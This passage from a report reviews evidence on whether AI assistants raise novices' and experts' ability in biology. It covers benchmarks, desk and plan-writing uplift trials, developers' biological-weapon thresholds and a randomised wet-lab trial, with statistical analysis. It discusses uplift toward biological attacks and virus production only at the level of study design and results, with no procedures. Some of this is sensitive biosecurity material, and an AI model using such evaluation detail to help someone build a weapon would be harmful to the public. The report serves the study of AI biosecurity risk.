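The institute has also tested models on pictures, such as photographs of a contaminated dish or an instrument reading. It based these questions on the problems a novice would face when following a protocol, and worded them as a novice might. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three sets of such questions. Until recently, models gave much worse advice than a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory could, but in mid-2025 they beat the experts for the first time.

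Models did less well on longer tasks. In one computer-based design exercise, they could carry out individual steps but struggled to complete the whole exercise. The report doesn't cover the models of 2026, which may do better.

### Weaker results on protocol questions

Models do not outscore humans on every test. FutureHouse, an American non-profit that builds AI systems for science, published the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench) in 2024. Its multiple-choice questions cover practical research tasks, including reading figures, searching databases and handling protocols. AI companies often use parts of it in their safety assessments.

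In the ProtocolQA test, a model gets a lab protocol containing an error and must say what to change to get the intended result. For example, a protocol for inflating a balloon with yeast might call for boiling water, which kills the yeast and leaves the balloon limp. The right answer would be to let the water cool first. GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model from early 2026 built mainly for programming, scored 43.8%, below the expert baseline of 54%.

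This is hard to reconcile with the British results, where every leading model had beaten the experts at troubleshooting. Progress over time can't explain the difference, because GPT-5.3 Codex is newer than any model in the British report. Its focus on programming may have lowered its score somewhat, but more of the difference probably comes from the tests, which use different questions, expert baselines and grading methods. A question about a familiar technique may require only general knowledge, whereas a faulty protocol requires the model to find one wrong detail among many correct ones.

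Both results can therefore be right, and "better than experts at troubleshooting" is too broad a summary of either. A novice with a limp balloon needs the assistant to list the usual causes, which models do well. If the fault is one odd instruction on the card, she needs the assistant to read the card closely, and the ProtocolQA score is a reason to be more cautious about how well models do that.

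Companies that sell to laboratories have made a similar complaint about the older tests. Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* introduces BenchBench-Protocol, which his company, Benchling, built from thousands of real experiments to test whether models can troubleshoot and improve protocols as expert scientists do. He argues that models know an extraordinary amount of biology but need to get better at reasoning in the laboratory. The Los Alamos researchers drew the same distinction between knowing biology and doing it. Benchling sells software to scientists, so it has a commercial interest in describing a gap that better products could fill.

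### From tidy questions to raw data

Laboratory results are messier than exam questions. The balloon may swell halfway and stop, and the second bottle, the one without sugar, may also swell a little. Someone has to decide whether that is a leak, a mistake or a real effect before textbook knowledge becomes useful.

In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues argue that the vast majority of biology benchmarks miss this side of research because their questions are narrow and test only knowledge. Their benchmark has 750 tasks written by experts. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) says the tasks imitate work that includes interpreting incomplete evidence and reconciling conflicting results. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) applies a similar idea to computational biology, where a researcher must judge whether a pattern in the data reflects biology or noise, and whether the data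 can answer the question.

BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI released on 6 November 2026, has 100 routine laboratory tasks in which an AI agent (a model that can take several steps and use tools) interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that the benchmark uses raw data because earlier ones often relied on charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, which may leave out the failed experiments, unclear pictures and conflicting observations of everyday work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some respects.

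The point about published images applies especially to novices. Textbook photographs show experiments that worked, or failures clear enough to teach from, while beginners mostly produce results too unclear to publish. If an assistant has learned largely from clear cases, its advice may be least reliable for beginners, who need it most. This is plausible, but confirming it would require testing assistants on beginners' own data.

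Some evidence, however, suggests that models can make sense of real data. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from LAB-Bench, gave agents real laboratory records and found that they interpreted previous experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Models' performance seems to depend on how messy the data are and how much they have to decide for themselves.

Developers have begun to include such tasks in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes several from November 2026. One exploratory test, Bio-Probe, used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, and GPT-6.2 Astra had to estimate whether an experiment would support a given hypothesis. Another test gave the model a project with harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. The project would take weeks in a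 real laboratory, and the model had to plan the work, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance.

The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, and OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result. Both tests are closer to real research than a set of questions is. However, Bio-Probe's 21 results are too few to distinguish good models from slightly better ones, and the simulation leaves out physical handling errors, such as a dripping pipette.

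### What a benchmark leaves out

The experts who write VCT questions have already picked out the facts that matter, which a novice often can't do. The British questions with novice-style wording and photographs partly address this, so success on them is more relevant to uplift than an equally high score on expert questions.

Most of these tests also score one answer at a time. Cai describes the VCT as limited because it measures only single-turn conversations. An experiment involves a series of decisions, so small error rates compound. If an assistant is right about each of ten decisions 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

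That sum is about right unless the novice notices that something has gone wrong and asks again, which she can do in a conversation but a benchmark usually doesn't allow for. In that case it is too pessimistic. A benchmark can therefore overstate or understate how useful an assistant is in practice, depending on the user. The UK AI Security Institute says its tests may generally underestimate the most that models can do, and models often do better with well-chosen tools.

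Leakage occurs when the text a model learned from includes a test question and its answer. The model may then repeat the answer without being able to work it out, in which case its score overstates how it would do on a new problem. The questions in the successor to LAB-Bench are on a public website, which lets other researchers check and reuse them but makes leakage more likely. The British institute keeps its questions private, and Bio-Probe uses unpublished results.

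Models can also score well by using shortcuts, for instance if the correct statements in a test tend to be longer or more carefully worded than the false ones. SecureBio has made a second version of the VCT that is harder to beat with shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which suggests that shortcuts explain little of its result. The similar scores are weaker evidence against leakage, because the second version is an update of the first and may share much of its material.

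Despite these caveats, the high scores reflect real ability. Models have outscored experts on both public and private questions, in several formats, and in tests by two independent organisations. Leakage or shortcuts are unlikely to explain all of these results. For theory and much written troubleshooting, an assistant in 2026 can very probably give better answers than a typical expert could from memory.

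But benchmarks test models without a human user. The Hindustan Times article reports that novices who took the VCT with help from LLMs scored 28%, about half what the latest models scored alone, though the novices may have used older models.

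## Experiments in which novices answer questions and write plans

That 28% matches a result that Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026, and their participants did use older models, mostly from the first half of 2025. Their experiment is probably the most detailed public test of how much assistants help novices with desk tasks, meaning questions, plans and computer exercises that involve no laboratory material. Novices did far better with LLMs than with the internet alone, but most of their answers were still wrong. In other trials, people write a long plan and experts grade it. Those trials have been smaller, and the recent ones mostly test experts rather than novices.

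### How Zhang and colleagues tested novices

Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data for training them, ran the study with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. Over two months, the ten people who answered the written questions alternated between having LLMs for one question and only the internet for the next. Each person therefore served as her own comparison, and an unusually able participant raised the scores in both conditions. The order was fixed, not random, and a participant could learn something from an LLM that helped her on a later question without one. If that happened, the measured gain is smaller than the true one.

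The researchers randomly assigned each of the 47 people who took the coding tasks to one condition, and most did a single long task.

The tasks came from eight benchmarks, including 60 questions from the VCT, 40 on working with human pathogens and 40 from the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. People had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions, six hours for a question from World-Class Biology and 13 hours for the longest task, a virology design exercise. Every half hour they wrote down their best answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100. They could stop once they had made no real progress since the last check.

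Participants in the LLM condition could switch freely between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and they sent about a third of their messages to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once an hour they could use Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a long report, and they did so in 37.5% of tasks. Participants in the internet-only condition searched through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summaries. The researchers could not rule out that some of these participants secretly used a chatbot. But most of those answering the written questions worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat.

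### How much the assistants added

Across all the tests, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with LLMs as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Multiplying 5% by 4.16 would give about 21%, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, so the calculation has to go through the odds instead. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. If $p$ is the accuracy with LLMs, then

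$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 4.16 \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.219$$

$$p \approx \frac{0.219}{1.219} \approx 0.18$$

This is close to the published accuracy, and the small difference probably comes from rounding. With the starting point held at 5%, the interval corresponds to accuracies from about 12% to 27%. Even 12% is more than double the starting point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain.

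On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with LLMs and 5.1% without, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. On the test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with LLMs and 10.4% without, while experts scored 31.0%. The gain was larger on the VCT as a ratio (5.4 against 4.0) but larger on the pathogen test in percentage points (31 against 23).

Both tests use all-or-nothing marking, so the novices' scores understate what they understood. If each VCT question had five independent statements, as in the earlier example, a score of 5.1% would correspond to judging about 55% of the statements correctly, which is little better than chance. A score of 27.7% would correspond to about 77%, and the virologists' score to about 74%. On this rough conversion, the internet barely helped these novices, and LLMs brought them up to expert level. The researchers also measured how far each answer was from the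 correct set of statements, and participants with LLMs came closer at every half-hour check.

However, the experts spent only 15 to 30 minutes on a question, without LLMs or help from colleagues, while novices could take 90 minutes. The experts might well have scored higher with as much time. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a novice with an assistant is as good as a virologist, let alone a virologist who has the same assistant.

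On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the experts scored higher than novices with LLMs (32.5% against 25.3%), even though the experts had less time. Biologists routinely use the techniques in that test, so the experts may have needed less time to think or look things up.

The largest gap was on a coding exercise, where participants averaged 77.8% with LLMs and 16.7% without. Only about 15 people did each of these exercises, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. On another exercise, everyone scored zero with or without LLMs.

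LLMs did not improve scores on the longest task, the virology design exercise. Participants with LLMs scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers suspect that they made the task too easy for the internet-only group by giving everybody the key scientific paper at the start, which left participants mostly to read and interpret it rather than find it. The researchers also left a required section out of the instructions, but this affected both groups and so is unlikely to explain why the LLMs didn't help.

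If the researchers are right that the paper explains the null result, assistants help partly by finding the right source among many, and a novice who already has that source gains less. A professor who recommends the right paper might then provide much of the same benefit in a minute. But the result comes from one task with few participants, and nobody tested the explanation by running the same task without the paper.

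Novices with LLMs also improved from one check to the next on World-Class Biology, the pathogen test and one coding exercise, while the scores of those with only the internet stayed mostly flat. Most benchmarks use a single question and answer, which would not have measured this improvement.

### Why the models often did better alone

On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with LLMs. On LAB-Bench, a model alone scored 60.5% and novices with LLMs scored 42.2%.

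A novice could have matched a model's score by pasting in the whole question and copying the reply. If she scored lower, she must have done something else, such as leaving out part of the question, choosing a weaker model or changing a correct answer. Under strict marking, changing one part of a correct answer can lose the whole mark. Suppose an assistant correctly names old yeast, hot water and a leak as possible causes of the limp balloon. If the pupil crosses out the leak because she is sure her balloon was tight, she gets no marks.

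Some of a novice's changes to a model's answers will correct mistakes. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If a novice changes a quarter of the correct answers to wrong ones and corrects one in twenty of the wrong answers, she ends up with 47 correct answers. To beat the model, she would have to correct more answers than she makes wrong, which will be hard for someone who knows little biology.

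The transcripts and notes fit this account. About 83% of participants with LLMs tried to verify a model's output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and suggest that novices relied on the models too little.

The advice to defer to the model helps when the model outscores experts at the task, as it did here on several tests. It would help less with fixing a faulty protocol, since GPT-5.3 Codex scored below experts on ProtocolQA. A novice usually can't tell whether the model is better than experts at her task.

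The comparison with models alone also slightly favours the models, because the researchers could pick the highest-scoring model after marking the answers, whereas a novice had to choose one in advance. On the pathogen test, novices with LLMs scored 41.3%, practically the same as the average model's 41.1%.

On one test, Humanity's Last Exam, novices with LLMs scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. The exam is a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. The researchers take the result as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems, but it is weak evidence that people add something to the models. Some participants had found the exact questions online, which led the researchers to end this part of the study early. The test also had only 18 questions, so a score of 27.8% is five correct answers.

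### Confidence and understanding

Novices with LLMs were more confident than novices without them each time confidence was measured, but both groups were overconfident. When participants said they were 100% sure, their accuracy averaged about 45% with LLMs and 35% without, so the LLM group's confidence was slightly more reliable.

Someone who is certain has little reason to keep checking. Being wrongly certain loses a mark in an exam, but a pupil who is wrongly certain that her water was fine may spend an afternoon replacing the yeast. The assistant can make this worse because it improves her answer and raises her confidence at the same time, and she can't tell how much each has changed.

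The participants' written responses also showed more mixed feelings than their confidence ratings did. With LLMs, they rated the tasks as easier and expressed more gratitude, but also more frustration, and they felt overwhelmed more often. Zhang and colleagues think the models took over tedious work but produced long text that was hard to follow.

It is less clear what the participants understood. When asked after each task which kind of help had been most useful, they most often chose conceptual explanations (35%), followed by finding information (25%). Only 12% chose error detection. Yet when the researchers analysed the responses, corrections of major errors were among the clearest differences between the two conditions. They conclude that correcting errors may have contributed more to the higher scores than explaining did.

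Responses written with LLMs also explained biological mechanisms more often, by about 21 percentage points. But the researchers believe that many responses contained text from the models, so the study doesn't show whether a participant understood why the yeast died or just copied an explanation.

### Objections to the study

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with help from AI, objects that the figure of 4.16 draws attention away from the low scores. Novices with LLMs still got more than four out of five answers wrong, which is a good reason to give both accuracies alongside the ratio. But the marking accounts for some of the low scores, as the conversion to single statements shows, and experts didn't score high either.

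The value of a partly correct answer depends on how the novice uses it. If she is trying to find out why a balloon is limp, she can test possible causes one after another, so even an incomplete list helps. If every part of an answer must be right for any of it to work, the strict score is the better measure.

The post also argues that only the long virology task was truly dual-use, and that the other tasks were too harmless to show much about misuse. This goes too far, because SecureBio wrote the VCT specifically about dual-use methods. But the post is right that the long task was the most sensitive. It was also the only one without a gain, so the study's headline result rests on the other tasks.

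The small number of people is a more serious weakness. The same ten people gave all of the nearly 400 answers in the written tests, with about two participants for most questions. This is enough to show that LLMs helped those ten across a wide range of questions. It is much weaker evidence of how the gain varies between novices, or of whether a different ten would have gained as much.

Participants also knew which condition they were in, and those without LLMs may have tried less hard on questions they expected to fail. Some participants had experience in testing LLMs or writing prompts, so they may have gained more than ordinary novices would. Both effects would exaggerate the gain. Other features of the study would make it understate the gain, since the models are now more than a year old and hourly pay gives people less reason to persist than a goal of their own would. Nobody knows exactly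 how these effects balance out, but a gain this large is unlikely to disappear altogether.

Nearly 90% of the participants with LLMs mentioned no difficulty with the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than answers to a direct question would be, and many of the tasks may not have triggered the safeguards.

### Trials in which people write plans

Novices who write a plan have to decide for themselves which questions matter, put the answers in order and notice when two of them conflict. Plan-writing trials are therefore closer to what a person would do on her own than trials where the questions are supplied. Plans are harder to score than answers, and researchers keep their contents secret, so outsiders have to judge the trials by their design and overall results.

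The first large trials date from early 2024. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 36 people with different levels of experience to plan a hypothetical biological attack in teams. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two LLMs. Expert graders gave the teams with one model slightly lower scores than the internet-only teams, and the teams with the other model slightly higher ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Because each team produced a joint plan, the trial had far fewer than 36 independent results and could easily have missed a moderate effect. The teams used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

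OpenAI's trial, also from 2024, tested 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students who had studied some biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts used a research version that refused less often, while the students used the standard one in ChatGPT. Graders marked the answers on a ten-point scale. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI found that neither gain was statistically significant.

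The trial was too small to show whether GPT-4 helped. Suppose, for illustration, that scores within each group typically differed from the average by two points. With 25 people in each group, the confidence interval around a difference would extend about 1.1 points either way. A measured gain of 0.88 points would then be compatible with a true effect anywhere from a small loss to a gain of two points.

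Both trials tested models that companies have long since replaced. Anthropic's trials are more recent. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists a plan-writing trial only for Anthropic. It presumably covers only tests of recent models, since it omits OpenAI's earlier trial.

In Anthropic's 2025 trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards, so that refusals could not hide what information the model could provide, as they had in RAND's trial. Outside firms supplied the participants. The consultancy Deloitte, which had less reason than Anthropic's own staff to want a particular result, graded the plans against a detailed scheme.

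Zhang and colleagues describe the gain in marks in Anthropic's 2025 trials as notable, but they criticise the small size of the groups. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that novices scored somewhat higher with its model, but that even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would make it fail in reality.

A plan can score higher without being more likely to work. Suppose a rubric awards one point for each of ten parts of a plan for a school bakery. One pupil covers four parts and another, with an assistant, covers eight, but both forget that the school has no oven. The second plan scores twice as high, though neither would work. Style could also affect scores. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, responses written with LLMs were longer and contained more step-by-step lists, and a grader may give a well-organised plan the benefit of the doubt.

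Anthropic's later trials no longer used novices. The November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a virology trial that Anthropic labels "ASL-4", its name at the time for a level of risk above the one it already assumed. Participants with doctorates who used Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on the virology task as those who had only the internet. The card for Opus 4.6 describes a similar trial and another in what Anthropic calls creative biology.

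Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports further trials with expert biologists. Those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a gain of 27 percentage points and a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio is lower than for Opus 4.5, although Mythos Preview is the stronger model. This doesn't necessarily mean the newer model helped less, because the ratio also depends on how well the comparison group did.

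According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the card, the experts' protocols still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, compared with 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, but with so few participants, this may reflect who took part more than how good the models were.

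An average number of failures is also a poor guide to the chance that a protocol has none. If mistakes were scattered at random with an average of $m$ per protocol, the share of protocols without any would be

$$P(\text{no failures}) = e^{-m}$$

The chance of a flawless protocol is about 1 in 700 for $m = 6.6$ and about 1 in 70 for $m = 4.3$, so reducing the average by a third would make one ten times as likely. Real mistakes aren't random, because careful people make fewer and some steps trip up nearly everyone. But the calculation shows why successes could rise rather suddenly after a steady, unremarkable improvement in average scores.

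### How developers turn results into thresholds

AI companies use these trials to decide how strictly to guard a model. They set a threshold of ability in advance and commit to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. A biological threshold is defined by who receives help and what the help would let them do. For example, OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for models that could meaningfully help people with a basic technical background create known threats, and a "Critical" level for models that could help experts create new ones.

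A trial can't show directly that a model has reached such a threshold, because no researcher will let a participant carry out the plan, so the company has to infer it from scores on substitute tasks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections as a precaution. It said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background develop such weapons.

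A scientist who wants to claim that an assistant helps must usually show that chance doesn't explain the gain, but a company that wants to release a model with light safeguards must show that any gain is too small to matter. A small trial, such as one with ten people in each group, often can't show either. Its inconclusive result then counts as no evidence of uplift under the first rule and as a reason for caution under the second. Much of the disagreement over whether trials have found uplift comes from people applying different rules to similar data.

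*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, explains the two thresholds that Anthropic now uses for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that can give significant help with known weapons to individuals or groups with a basic technical background, and Anthropic already treats several models as having reached it. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model would reach it if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise need. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 could not do this.

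The reviewers agree with that decision but consider the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have carried out the human evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Their grading was subjective, and no third party checked the conclusion. The reviewers also suspect that one automated test underestimated the model's ability, because they calculate that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources for the same task.

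Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026, and Anthropic again decided that its model had not reached CB-2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from the system card. Teams had 16 hours for a scientific task on either rare earths or viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model.

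Both figures are opinions about what would have happened without the model. A comparison group that worked without it would have been better evidence, because people often misjudge how much time a tool has saved them. The graders also gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and they found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were. A model can save an expert weeks of reading and calculation and still be bad at predicting which ideas would work.

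thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2 but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed the decision. Each new model scores somewhat higher than the last, and Anthropic then judges whether the increase matters. Such a method could miss a gradual change. If every model is 20% better than the one before, no single release looks like a leap, yet ability doubles in four releases ($1.2^4 \approx 2.07$). The threshold itself can also move. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August includes an updated threshold for novel weapons. There may be good reasons for an update, but it makes decisions before and after it harder to compare.

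A number fixed in advance would be more transparent, but the ratios of 1.97 and 1.7 in Anthropic's trials show how much such a number can depend on the task and the comparison group. A company could also meet a fixed target by choosing an easy test. A sensible compromise would be to publish beforehand which results would count as worrying, and to explain any decision that departs from those criteria.

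The thresholds affect what an ordinary novice can get. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2, the widely available version, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, Opus 5. Organisations can apply through a verification programme for Mythos 5.2, which has looser restrictions.

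### Whether trained people gain more than novices

Most public discussion has been about novices, but some researchers think that people with training matter more. A trained biologist asks better questions and may need help with only one thing. A novice lacks nearly everything, so even a great deal of help from an assistant could leave her far from success.

OpenAI's 2024 trial seems to support this, because both groups did the same tasks and the experts gained more than the students. The experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points, compared with 0.25 for the students, and the completeness of their answers rose by 0.82 points, compared with 0.41. But the experts also had the less restricted model, which may explain some of the difference. The difference between the two groups' gains is also more uncertain than either gain alone. Under the same invented spread of two points, the 0.63-point gap in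 accuracy would have an interval of about 1.6 points either way, so the trial is compatible with the students gaining more.

Later trials can't be compared so directly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, or 12 percentage points. The experts with Mythos Preview improved by a factor of 1.7, or 27 points. Which group gained more depends on whether the gain is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so they provide little evidence about who benefits more.

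Whether novices or experts gain more from an assistant can depend on how the gain is measured. Suppose an assistant raises the share of beginners who bake a good loaf from 10% to 30%, and the share of trained bakers who do so from 60% to 90%. The beginners gain more as a ratio (3 against 1.5), but the bakers gain more in percentage points (30 against 20) and by odds ratio (6 against about 3.9). All three measures are valid, so anyone who claims that experts gain more should say which one they mean.

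The risk to the public depends more on how many additional people succeed than on the average gain, so a small gain among a large group can matter more than a large gain among a small one. Suppose a town has 10,000 people new to baking and 100 bakers. If an assistant raises the beginners' success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, they produce 40 more good loaves. If it raises the bakers' rate from 50% to 80%, they produce 30 more. This is the best argument for continuing to study novices, but it doesn't apply if their success rate is zero both with and without the assistant.

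The main reason to study experts is timing. People who can already judge an answer will probably benefit from a new model first, so a trial with experts gives an earlier warning. A company that waits until novices succeed may learn of the danger too late. But a trial with experts can't show how many more people could gain a dangerous skill with an assistant's help, and those are the people Amodei's argument about motive and ability concerns.

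Companies would learn more by giving the same tasks to complete beginners, people with a biology degree and experienced researchers, and having each person alternate between an assistant and the internet alone. Zhang and colleagues showed with ten participants that such a design is workable. It would suit experts especially well, because they differ so much from one another that two small groups of them are hard to compare. The claim that trained people gain more is plausible but will remain unproven until someone runs such a trial with a current model.

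## Experiments in which novices work in a laboratory

In the desk study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with LLMs answered correctly more than three times as often as novices with only the internet. In the one large laboratory trial so far, novices with LLMs were no more likely to complete a sequence of core tasks, although they seem to have got somewhat further through the sequence. Both studies used models from about the same period, so the models' age is unlikely to explain the difference. But the laboratory trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

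### How the Active Site trial worked

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues, most of them at a research non-profit called Active Site, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. There were 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours per person. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to have LLMs as well as the internet, and 76 to have only the internet.

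Participants had five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the "core" sequence because together they model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically separate, so that no task used the results of the one before it.

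Each task came with a goal but no protocol. Participants had to find a procedure, pick the supplies from a list that also contained irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. The trial therefore tested whether people could find and understand a protocol as well as carry it out. Participants were trained only in safety, and the staff gave no technical advice. They could try each task as often as they liked, but they were not allowed to study the topics at home.

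The LLM group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The group also got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August, but had them only for the last weeks. Everyone, including the internet-only group, had four hours of training in how to use LLMs before the random assignment.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their results did not. Each participant had a secret code and a pseudonym. Two couriers collected the samples, and staff assessed them in batches that mixed both groups. The assessment relied mainly on laboratory measurements, which fluent writing can't affect, though it might influence someone grading a written plan.

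Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counted them as having failed, so that a group wouldn't look better because its weaker members gave up. Sixty-four people in each group attended regularly, so dropping out didn't favour either group. Four people in the internet-only group admitted to occasionally using AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

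The Frontier Model Forum paid for part of the trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The AI developers it represents might welcome a result that makes their products look safe. But the researchers assigned participants at random, used blinded assessment, and registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, which left little opportunity to influence the result.

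### The main result

The researchers chose one main outcome in advance, the share of people who succeeded at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from LLMs cutting the success rate to about a quarter to LLMs multiplying it by more than two and a half.

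The P value was 0.759. This is the probability of a result at least as favourable to LLMs as the observed one if LLMs made no difference. Researchers usually call a gain statistically significant only if the value is below 0.05. The value was high because the result was slightly unfavourable to LLMs and the test was "one-sided", meaning that it was designed to detect only a benefit.

So few people finished that chance could change the result. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt the virus task, so those who finished were the people who succeeded at both the virus and cloning tasks. With LLMs, 14 people produced the virus and 12 did the cloning, but only four did both. Without LLMs, nine people produced the virus and 14 did the cloning, and five did both. If two more people with LLMs had finished, the risk ratio would have been about 1.2. Active Site's *Does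 frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, also notes that one or two lucky participants can change the result.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

A trial can fail to find a difference because there is none or because it had little chance of detecting one. A trial's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Before the trial, the researchers used pilot simulations to estimate that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the core sequence. If those estimates had been right, the trial would have had 90% power with about 75 people in each group.

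On those figures, about 14 people would have finished without LLMs and 31 with them, but only five and four did. The estimate for cell culture without LLMs was close (53%, against 55% in the trial). However, the planners had expected 58.5% of that group to manage the cloning and 42% to produce the virus, and only 18% and 12% did. Since finishing required success at every task, the effects of these two shortfalls multiplied.

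With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which here means a near doubling of the success rate, from the internet-only group's 6.6% to about 12%. Its chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 was 73%. With five finishers in the internet-only group, about 13 people with LLMs would have had to finish for the gain to be statistically significant.

A standard formula uses the success rates with LLMs ($p_A$) and with the internet only ($p_I$) to give the number of people $n$ that each group needs for 90% power in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level:

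$$n \approx (1.645+1.282)^2 \times \frac{p_I(1-p_I)+p_A(1-p_A)}{(p_A-p_I)^2}$$

To reliably detect a rise from 6.6% to 12%, a study would need well over 400 people in each group, more than five times as many as took part.

However, the trial is strong evidence against an effect as large as its planners assumed. They expected a gap of 21.6 percentage points. The measured gap was −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, so even the upper end is less than a third of what they expected. The risk ratio does not rule out the expected effect, because the expected ratio (40.4/18.8, or about 2.1) lies inside the measured interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The two results are compatible because the success rate was so low that even doubling it would add few successes. The interval in percentage points suggests that mid-2025 models would have added at most about 70 finishers per 1,000 people like those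 in the trial.

### Individual tasks and intermediate steps

The success rates for single tasks are higher, so they show more.

| Task | With LLMs | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid handling | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
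| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues had planned to test for a difference on every task except liquid handling, which they treated as a warm-up. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding with LLMs and 55.3% without (P = 0.059).

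That result came from a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that LLMs reduce success, would have given a P value of roughly 0.1. The researchers also ran four such tests without correcting for their number, because they considered each task a distinct skill. If LLMs had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one of the four would look significant is $1-0.95^4$, or about 19%. However, the researchers had also planned a supporting analysis of the people who attended regularly. In that group, 79.7% succeeded with LLMs and 62.5% without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than the full comparison, because people who keep attending may differ from those who don't.

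People with LLMs also learned cell culture faster. Half of them had succeeded after about 31 days, compared with 45 days in the internet-only group, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. The researchers had specified the timing analysis in advance but labelled it exploratory. Participants worked on several tasks at once, so the dates partly reflect which task they chose to do first. Together, these results make a modest benefit in cell culture fairly likely.

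Biologists usually learn cell culture from a mentor, but 55% of the novices in the internet-only group, who had no LLMs, managed it with the help of websites and videos.

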